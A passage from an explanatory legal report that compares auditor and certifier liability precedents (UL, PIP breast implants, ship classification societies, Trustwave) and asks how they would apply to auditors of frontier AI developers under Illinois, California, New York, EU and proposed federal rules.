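- The auditor had taken on a duty that the developer owed to the patient.
- The harm happened because the developer or the patient relied on the auditor's work.

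The auditor would meet the first condition if the developer switched off its network monitoring after reading the clean report, leaving the hospital in more danger than before the audit. It would meet the second if it had taken over the job of approving connections. An embedded evaluator with the power to block a connection might come close to meeting this condition, but an auditor who only reviews the past year would not. The auditor would meet the third if the developer had dropped one of its own checks because it trusted the audit.

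Courts disagree about what counts as increasing a risk. Some compare a careless audit with a careful one, and by that standard almost every careless audit increases the risk. Many compare it with no audit at all, which is much better for auditors because a careless audit that changes nobody's behaviour then does not increase the risk.

Unlike the New York and Section 552 rules on lost money, neither section requires the auditor to have known of a particular person or transaction. A hospital patient can do nothing about a model's network restrictions, whereas a lender can protect itself. Courts have also worried less about unlimited claims when the harm is physical, because a defective product usually injures a limited number of people, while a false balance sheet can mislead anyone who sees a copy. Benjamin Cardozo, who protected the auditors in *Ultramares*, had ruled 15 years earlier that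 a driver could sue a carmaker he had no contract with after a defective wheel collapsed. The argument that physical injuries are limited in number is weaker for AI, since one model can run in thousands of places at once.

Certifiers have some protection because they are responsible only for what they undertook to do. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected workers' claim against a contractor, Carlisle, because Carlisle had never undertaken to give them comprehensive safety training. *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* concerned a man who had repaired small appliances and had cancer from asbestos when he died. His family sued the laboratory that had certified the appliances as safe. The laboratory won without a trial because it had not undertaken to protect him from asbestos.

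States also differ. In *Miller v. City of Camden*, a majority of South Carolina's highest court rejected the wider liability in Section 324A but still let a jury decide whether a company had volunteered to monitor a danger for others' benefit.

An auditor can therefore reduce its exposure to liability by agreeing to check less. If it undertakes only to compare twelve approvals with the network log, it has a good defense against a suit by the family of someone killed in a biological attack. But narrow engagements protect the public less, and Section 324A gives auditors a reason to prefer them even where a broader one would be more useful.

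### An extinguisher and a pair of shoes

In January 1963 Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire in a Virginia apartment building when an extinguisher exploded and injured him. Its label carried the word "Inspected" and the name of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit testing organisation sponsored by fire insurers. UL had not made or sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead.

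In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a federal district judge in Delaware found no earlier decision on whether a testing company was liable in this situation. He applied Section 324A and ruled that UL would have to pay if it had carelessly approved a dangerous design and the design had injured Hempstead. He compared the risk with what it would have been if UL had taken care in deciding whether to approve the design, the comparison that favours victims.

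The ruling only let the case go to trial. UL denied being careless and blamed the manufacturer for badly joining the extinguisher's steel body to its bronze collar. But the judge gave weight to the county's fire code, which let officials accept an extinguisher because a recognised laboratory had listed it. If regulators accept an AI auditor's certificate in place of their own checks, victims will find it easier to argue that the audit was necessary for their protection.

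In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine that told readers it had satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. According to the complaint, the magazine had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. The California Court of Appeal let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because the magazine had lent its reputation to the shoes, for its own profit, to persuade people to buy them.

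The court rejected two of the magazine's defences that matter to auditors. The magazine argued that "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court said that someone who claims special knowledge of a product can be liable for a careless opinion as well as a false statement of fact. Writing "in our opinion" would therefore give a safety auditor less protection against a claim by an injured reader than against one by a lender. The court also held that the seal's promise of only a refund or a replacement did not limit what the magazine owed for an injury.

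But the court refused to hold the magazine liable without proof of carelessness. The court reasoned that the magazine had at most examined samples, so it should not be liable for one pair that the factory made badly. An AI auditor could make the same argument if it had carefully tested 59 connections and one of the other 5,941 caused the damage.

Endorsing a product also differs from publicising it. The California Court of Appeal's *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987) dismissed a claim against a magazine that had run an advertisement without endorsing the product. An evaluator that publishes test scores falls somewhere between endorsing a model and publicising it. It claims expertise, but it does not tell anyone that the model is safe to use unless it draws a conclusion from the scores.

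Neither organisation stopped certifying. UL's testing business is now a listed company, and *Good Housekeeping* still awards its seal. Both could control their exposure to lawsuits by choosing what to test, and most of the products they approved could hurt only a few people at a time.

### The breast implants TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. To sell them in the European Union, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check medical devices. It hired the German certification group TÜV Rheinland.

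TÜV assessed PIP's system for designing, making and checking its implants, and examined the design file. The file specified a medical silicone gel from a supplier called Nusil, but from late 2002 PIP used a cheap industrial gel in many implants. TÜV visited PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The women then sought compensation from TÜV, Medical Xpress (2018) reported.

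The most damaging evidence against TÜV was a mismatch between PIP's gel purchases and its production. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, describes how PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the Nusil records alone. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have noticed that the recorded gel purchases did not account for the implants PIP was making.

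PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. A surprise visit would have exposed it, and so would asking Nusil how much approved gel it had delivered, but TÜV did neither. The trial court also noted that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents.

TÜV replied that its job was to check by sampling whether PIP followed the approved system. It said that matching purchases to production would have meant separating one gel from many other materials and allowing for stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. The reply is a reasonable defence of not reconciling every material every year, but a much weaker one for a year in which PIP bought none of the main ingredient.

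An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by checking that twelve models had approvals while ignoring chip-use records that showed a thirteenth large training run. Surprise checks would also help, because staff who know which week the auditor is coming can tidy up the connections beforehand.

#### The European court's ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The law firm CMS (2017) reports that a court in Frankenthal rejected her claim in 2013 and that she lost again on appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of notified bodies.

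The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

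The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but it left each country's courts to decide whether a patient could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The purpose of the check helped the claimant in *Schmitt* because it was meant to protect patients like her, whereas in *Caparo*, a case on company accounts, the purpose of the audit defeated the investor's claim.

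#### German and French outcomes

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV had any warning signs to act on. In 2020 the same court ruled in another PIP case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court. German courts do not appear to have ordered TÜV to pay anyone since.

The French litigation took longer and cost TÜV far more. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay about €3,400 each to some 1,700 women as an advance on their compensation. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, after it had paid €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The women faced demands to repay the money until the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 ruling in October 2018 and ordered a new trial.

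Meanwhile the Toulon court had decided a second case in January 2017, awarding 20,000 women €60 million in advance payments. In February 2021 the Aix court changed its position and held TÜV responsible. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called this the first such finding by an appeal court. It ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A Paris court also found against TÜV that year, but only for implants from September 2006 onwards.

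In May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of TÜV's fault final. It sent the question of when TÜV's liability began to a court in Lyon, because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although PIP's fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have spotted it at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation also struck down the Paris court's limit and a Versailles ruling in TÜV's favour, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

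The first final awards, rather than advances, came on 29 January 2026, more than 15 years after the discovery of the fraud. The Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay between €6,000 and €47,000 to each of 371 women, most of them British. Their lawyer expects a series of similar decisions over two years, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

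The difference between the countries is partly legal. French law makes people liable for harm caused by their fault, whether or not they owed the victim a special duty. A German claimant had to show that TÜV had broken a contract or a protective law. The evidence also mattered, since the French judges could use purchasing figures from a criminal investigation, while the German judges in Schmitt's case saw no warning signs.

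TÜV Rheinland continued to certify medical devices after the scandal, because manufacturers still needed certification from a notified body to sell higher-risk devices in the EU. Since 2021, EU rules have required surprise audits at least once every five years and made notified bodies carry liability insurance. In 2026 the EU was considering a reform that would largely abolish the surprise audits, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. TÜV-Verband opposes the change. It represents certifiers, who earn money from audits, but the PIP case supports its objection.

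### Ship inspectors and the sea

Shipowners pay classification societies to inspect their ships against the societies' own technical rules and issue certificates. Insurers and ports rely on the certificates, and many governments also let the societies carry out legally required safety checks on their behalf. A careless inspection can therefore harm people who had no say in choosing the inspector.

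In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship carrying lead and zinc, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first wanted permanent repairs, which would have delayed the voyage. He then agreed to temporary ones, and the ship sank within days of sailing. The cargo was worth about $6 million. Its owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

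The House of Lords ruled for the society in 1995, by four votes to one. The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and accepted that the cargo owners had lost property, not just money, but the majority thought a duty of care would be unfair. International shipping rules already divided the risk between cargo owners and shipowners, who insured on that basis, and making the society liable would add another layer of insurance and litigation. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, also feared that societies would become defensive, perhaps avoiding the risky ships that most needed inspecting. Lord Lloyd dissented because the surveyor had allowed a damaged ship to sail and the cargo had sunk as a result.

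An English court was less protective of a certifier whose mistake injured someone. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed, injuring a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association that had authorised him owed the passenger a duty of care. It saw no equivalent of the shipping rules that had shared out the loss of the cargo, and passengers can hardly insure against injury the way traders insure cargo.

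#### The Erika and the Prestige

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil, polluting some 400 kilometres of coast. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship. In 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA of pollution, along with the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, and the representatives of the ship's owner and manager. The court found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate despite corrosion that called for a closer inspection.

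The court fined RINA €175,000 and made the four defendants jointly responsible for damages of about €192 million, which an appeal court raised to about €200 million in 2010. By then Total had paid most of the victims' compensation. An international treaty on oil spills directs claims to the shipowner and protects many of the people who work for the ship, unless they act recklessly. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld the convictions and treated RINA's fault as reckless.

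RINA also argued unsuccessfully that it shared the legal immunity of Malta, whose flag the *Erika* flew, because it had inspected the ship on Malta's behalf. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a blanket version of the same argument in a case brought against RINA in Italy by relatives of people who had died on a ferry it had certified. An auditor that checks AI developers under a government licence should not assume that it will share the government's immunity.

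Spain had much less success suing a certifier in New York. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain's north-western coast in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had certified the ship, for about $1 billion. In 2010 a federal judge held that ABS owed a coastal state no duty of ordinary care. The shipowner controlled the ship and was responsible for keeping it seaworthy, while ABS inspected it only occasionally.

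An appeal court upheld the result in 2012 without deciding whether ABS owed Spain a duty. It assumed that Spain could recover if ABS had been reckless, but found too little evidence of recklessness to justify a trial. The law therefore remained unclear after nine years of litigation, and a classification society that certified a tanker despite a credible warning that it was falling apart might still lose such a case.

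American courts have also protected classification societies from claims by their own clients. After the cruise ship *Sundancer* sank, its owner claimed $264 million from ABS, which had charged $85,000 for its work. A federal appeal court ruled for ABS in 1993, partly because the fee was too small for anyone to expect it to cover insurance against the loss of the ship. This argument would be weaker for an AI auditor earning $20 million, but a $5 billion disaster would still cost 250 times the fee, and a court might well doubt that the developer had paid the auditor to carry that risk.

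RINA and ABS both remain major classification societies. Owners need their certificates to get insurance and enter many ports, so the societies can spread the cost of insurance and occasional lawsuits across thousands of ships. Their contracts also limit what owners can claim. EU law lets a member country agree in advance to cap what it recovers from a society whose carelessness, while inspecting on the country's behalf, caused damage the country has to pay for. The cap must be at least €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. It makes a society's liability to governments more predictable, but victims can still sue the society directly, as the *Erika*'s did.

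An AI auditor would have only a few clients, so it would be harder to spread one large loss among them. But if developers could not operate without its report, the auditor could charge them for the risk, which could put it in a better position than the classification societies.

### Trustwave and the stolen card numbers

Trustwave, an American security company, assesses whether businesses that handle payment cards meet the card industry's security standard. Hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, soon after an assessor had certified Target as compliant. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave for the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraudulent purchases. The banks alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems and missed serious weaknesses.

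Trustwave denied that it had monitored Target's network or taken on responsibility for its security. Both banks dropped their suits within weeks, before any court had considered whether Trustwave owed them a duty. Target later settled with a group of banks for about $39 million. Victims have less reason to sue an assessor when its client can afford to pay them, as Target could. The women with PIP implants had no solvent manufacturer to sue.

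The second suit came from a customer, the casino operator Affinity Gaming, which had hired Trustwave in 2013 to investigate a theft of card data. Trustwave reported that it had contained the intrusion, but another security company later found that hackers were still getting in. Affinity sued in Nevada in December 2015, alleging that Trustwave had examined only a small part of its network. The case appears to have ended without a trial, so no court decided how good the investigation had been. Trustwave was working as an investigator, not a certifier, but embedded evaluators may face similar claims if they tell a developer that a problem is fixed.

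A suit against another assessor, Savvis, went further on the question of duty. Savvis had certified CardSystems, a payment processor that suffered a huge data breach in 2005. Merrick Bank said it had taken on CardSystems only after seeing the certification, and had lost about $16 million. In 2010 a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the claim. The bank's loss was purely financial, but it could point to a particular decision that the certificate was meant to inform, roughly as Section 552 requires.

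No court in these suits ordered a security assessor to pay for a breach. Customers whose card numbers are stolen usually suffer little physical harm, and assessors seldom report to the banks that bear the cost. This helps explain why firms will sign security reports, including the SOC 2 reports that AI developers already buy, even though breaches are common.

### Which rule would govern harm from a certified AI developer

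No court appears to have ruled on a claim against an evaluator or auditor of AI models, and legal scholars have written much more about the liability of developers than about that of their auditors. The table is therefore an inference from the older American cases. It assumes that the auditor was careless but honest, and that its work covered the control that failed.

| Harm | Main loss | Rule that would probably govern the auditor's liability |
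|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone carry out a biological attack | Deaths and illness | Sections 311 and 324A |
| The attack closes nearby businesses | Money only | Usually no claim |
| An AI agent breaks into a hospital and a patient dies | A death | Sections 311 and 324A |
| An AI agent breaks into a company, which pays for repairs and loses sales | Mostly money | Section 552, or near-privity in New York |
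| Thieves copy a model | Money lost by the developer and its investors | The audit contract for the developer; Section 552 or securities law for investors |
| The thieves use the model to injure people | Deaths and injuries | Sections 311 and 324A, with a longer chain of causes |

The rules on duty would protect an auditor least after a biological attack. The Accord names biosecurity as an area that developers' controls must cover, and an auditor who agreed to test those controls could hardly claim not to know whom the controls protected. The attacker's crime would not necessarily excuse the auditor either, because the controls are meant to stop such a person.

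The families would probably find it harder to prove what caused the deaths. They would have to show that the model gave the attacker important help, that a careful audit would have found the weakness, and that the developer would then have fixed it in time. In the PIP case, the judges could trace the missing gel through the company's purchase records. A conversation with a model may leave a log, but experts could still disagree about whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model's help.

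If the attack also emptied a city's restaurants for a month, the owners would probably get nothing from the auditor. Tort law has traditionally not let people recover purely economic losses caused by negligence, as Open Casebook's *Duty* explains, and the owners would not have relied on the audit as Section 552 requires. In 2019 California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of their neighbourhood. It limited recovery to cases of injury or property damage because claims for lost trade would otherwise have no clear limit.

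An intrusion by an AI agent is harder to classify because one event can cause several kinds of loss. If the agent wrecked a factory's machines by changing their settings, that would be property damage, and the physical-harm rules would apply. Courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property, so companies in different states could have different claims after the same attack. A company that only lost a week's sales would have to show that it had relied on the audit, for example because the auditor knew its report would help the developer win the company as a customer.

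The theft of a model would at first harm mainly the developer, which could sue the auditor under their contract, subject to any agreed cap on liability. The developer's investors would face the ordinary limits on claims over lost money. But if the thieves removed the model's safeguards and used it to shut down a hospital, the patients' families would have a claim for physical harm that the cap could not limit. The families would have to prove that better security would have stopped the theft, and the auditor would point out that it had checked the developer's defences, not the thieves' later use of the model.

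## Laws and bills that require audits of AI developers

Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor to check their safety governance, and the duty doesn't begin until 2028. California has passed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires a developer to get an audit. A bill in Congress would license auditors, require the largest developers to hire them, and override much of what the states have done. The Illinois law requires a signed report but doesn't specify what the auditor owes to people who rely on the report or get hurt, so courts would have to apply the older rules on accountants and certifiers.

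### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Each company must also hire an auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York have no such audit requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

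The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, including the rule that the developer must follow its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, approves releases and internal use, protects its models from theft and governs itself. The Act doesn't fix the level of any threshold, so a developer could pass even if it set a threshold too high to be useful. If the internet-access rule were in the framework, the auditor would have to decide whether the nine days in March were a "material deviation" and, if so, explain how the deviation happened.

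The Act does not name a level of assurance. The auditor must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", and the lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. These requirements sound like reasonable assurance, and a list of test results without a conclusion would clearly not meet them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but need not conclude that they operated effectively. The Act also does not set the period the report must cover, so a developer could try to comply with a report that covers a single day.

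Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing financial statements, and nobody has written an equivalent for AI safety. An accounting firm would probably use the AICPA's attestation standards, while an evaluator such as METR could choose its own methods and defend them as best practice.

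The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. If "financial interest" means only ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic despite their joint business group. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.

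Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. The report must list the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, so readers could at least compare how thorough two developers' auditors were.

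A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A thorough audit could easily cost more than the fine, and the $20 million audit in the earlier example would cost far more. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would.

### What an Illinois auditor could owe

The Act neither limits the auditor's liability nor gives anyone a new claim against it. It creates no private right to sue over violations but preserves rights under other laws, so the developer and outsiders could still bring the usual claims against the auditor. A court would first have to decide which state's law applied. For example, an auditor might examine a San Francisco developer under an Illinois law, and the developer's model might later hurt someone in Texas.

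An Illinois statute protects licensed accountants from most negligence claims by people who didn't hire them. An outsider can sue only if the accountant committed fraud or knew that the client's primary intent was for the work to benefit or influence the person suing. A bank that had only read an audit report on an AI developer's website would probably lose. The statute isn't expressly limited to financial losses, so an accounting firm might also use it against personal injury claims. An evaluator with no accounting licence would not have this protection, even though it would usually have far less money to pay a claim.

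In a state that follows Section 552, the bank could also invoke that section's wider rule for people under a public duty to give information. They are liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect, for losses in the kinds of transactions it covers. The Illinois Act does oblige the auditor to produce a report, but this rule would be unlikely to help the bank because lawmakers were worried about mass deaths and destruction rather than losses on loans.

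People injured in a catastrophe would have a stronger case. They could argue that the auditor owed them a duty because a law on catastrophic risk is meant to protect the public, a purpose the auditor could hardly deny. They would still have to meet one of the conditions in Section 324A, for example by showing that the developer had dropped one of its own checks because of the audit. The auditor could reply that it had agreed only to check compliance. If a single hospital patient had died, the auditor could also argue that the Act concerns much larger disasters.

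An auditor's working papers are usually its best evidence that it was careful, but the Illinois restrictions on copying could leave it without them. Before signing, an auditor would be wise to require the developer to keep a sealed set of everything the auditor had read, which both sides could open if someone sued.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", an audit of controls that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. A test of how well a model can hack would not normally count. An audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework probably would, because California already requires large developers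 to follow one. An auditor doing the Illinois audit in San Francisco might therefore also have to register in California, unless an exception for audits under earlier laws applies.

AB 1405's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. They cover any financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement, and Accenture would find it hard to argue that its work with Anthropic falls outside that description. Auditors also may not examine something they helped design or run, which would stop Goodfire from auditing the monitoring it provides to OpenAI. Anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

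The auditor must state what it could not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. A reader could learn from this that the developer had withheld its network logs, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer. The auditor must also keep the documents that support its results for ten years, which would be hard to do if a developer banned it from taking copies.

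Under AB 1405, an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the violation, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general. The bill does not mention damages. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed an earlier version of the bill and said that auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence.

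California's general law partly fills the gap. The *Bily* rule would govern most claims over lost money, and sections 311 and 324A would probably guide claims over injuries. California courts can also presume negligence if breaking a statute causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent and the victim is someone it was meant to protect. A victim might use this presumption against an auditor that had checked its own work, but would first have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

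The second law, SB 813, lets California designate AI auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but doesn't require anyone to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply, what qualifies them and when they lose the designation. An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year about its own methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not about the developers it has examined.

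California lawmakers have often considered requiring audits. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the legislature removed that requirement. The committee found several other bills that had lost audit requirements in the same way, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. On that view, the two new laws prepare for a later audit requirement. They also let the state delay that requirement for years.

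### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An early draft also required a yearly independent audit, but the enacted law does not. A developer could still hire an auditor voluntarily, and New York's near-privity rule would protect that auditor from liability to most outsiders who lost only money.

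The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but it does not require an audit of their governance. Signatories can skip the outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer in a hurry could too readily decide that no evaluator is suitable.

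Under the code, the developer sends available evaluation reports to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The code also has a small safe harbour for outside researchers who test models after release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, but this doesn't protect them from anyone else. As the breast-implant cases showed, a victim's claim against an evaluator could succeed in France and fail in Germany on similar facts.

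### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and every "very large" developer would have to retain one. The IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An IVO could not establish this by counting approvals, and a developer with a useless risk threshold should fail the assessment.

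In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon be out of date. But each IVO would then have to decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable until the department or the profession settled on one, and an auditor could be liable for a judgement on which experts disagree.

The bill is based on the Great American AI Act, a draft the two representatives released in June. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft gave IVOs a liability shield. If the July bill keeps the shield, people hurt by a certified developer's model could sue the developer but perhaps not the firm that approved its safeguards.

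Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. A large developer would take that more seriously than a one-time $3 million fine in Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose their own risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker. This would end the audits that Illinois requires. The federal requirement would cover fewer companies, because the threshold for a very large developer is $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A developer earning $1 billion a year would need an auditor under the Illinois law but not under the federal one.

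Illinois lets a developer meet its duties by following a designated federal law, but only if that law requires equivalent independent audits. This works only if Congress does not pre-empt the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the June draft's pre-emption clause would last three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could apply to all three states' frontier laws.

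In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has, by contrast, endorsed the three states' similar rules as a basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, so developers have to plan for Illinois audits even though Congress may abolish the requirement before the audits begin.

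### The measures compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Enacted; IVO rules due by 2028, registration required from 2029 | A bill; last recorded in House committee in September | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | In use since 2025; voluntary |
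| Who needs an audit? | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Nobody | Signatories, for tests of their riskiest models |
| Criteria | The Act and the developer's own framework | State law and industry standards, where they exist | Whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low | None | The code's rules on systemic risk |
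| Level of assurance | Not named; probably reasonable | Not named | A judgement of adequacy | None | Test findings, no opinion |
| Who does the work? | A competent third party | A registered auditor, which may also be an IVO | A licensed IVO | Nobody | A qualified outside evaluator |
| Who sees the report? | The developer; the public and two state bodies get a redacted copy | The developer | The federal licensing body, under the June draft | Nobody | The developer and the AI Office |
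| What protects the developer? | No private suits under the Act | A court can consider the audit as evidence | Relief from state audit laws | No audit-based protection | Easier proof of compliance with the AI Act |
| The auditor's liability | Not addressed; general law | Not addressed; possible loss of registration | A shield in the June draft | Not addressed | National law |

### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

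The idea of the IVO comes from academic work on regulation. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. They proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

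Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, turned this into a voluntary scheme. As Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explained, developers could choose to have an IVO certify that they met a heightened standard of care, and in return they would get some protection from lawsuits. A legislature can pass a reward more easily than a new obligation. But developers that expected to fail could stay out, and those with the worst safety governance would have the most reason to do so.

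Fathom's version also gave private regulators weaker powers. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark's regulators could impose serious penalties on a company without dropping it as a client. Fathom's IVOs could refuse or withdraw a certificate, which might lose them the client.

### How SB 813's safe harbour shrank

SB 813 began as Fathom's proposal, and its protection for developers became weaker in almost every major version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving certified developers "civil immunity" for harm their models caused. Pillsbury, a law firm, called the protection an affirmative defence, which a developer would have to raise and prove. Either way, the family of the patient who died in the hospital attack might have lost a lawsuit against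 the developer because a private body had certified it, even if they could prove that the developer had been careless.

By May 2025, SB 813 gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A plaintiff could rebut it by showing that the developer had been careless, which plaintiffs must show in an ordinary negligence case anyway. The presumption therefore protected developers less than it might seem to, though it might have helped them persuade a jury or get a weak case dismissed early.

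The presumption was gone by January 2026, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A committee amendment in July added a much milder rule, which the final law keeps. Under that rule, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from AI. A California court could probably have considered the audit without this rule. The rule applies whatever the auditor concluded, so the hospital patient's family could use an adverse report against the developer.

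The final law is fairer to victims than the original bill, under which a certifier's mistake could have deprived people of compensation from the developer. They might then have found that the certifier owed them nothing or couldn't pay. The legislature removed the protection from liability that certification would have given developers and kept the scheme voluntary, so SB 813 itself now gives developers very little reason to hire an IVO. Customers, insurers or a future law might still give them a reason.

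The legislature also removed much of the government's role in setting safety goals. Under the July version, a state commission would have written an "advanced safety standard", including criteria for whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Under the final law, the agency decides who is qualified to assess risk but does not set the acceptable level of risk.

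### Will competing auditors be too lenient?

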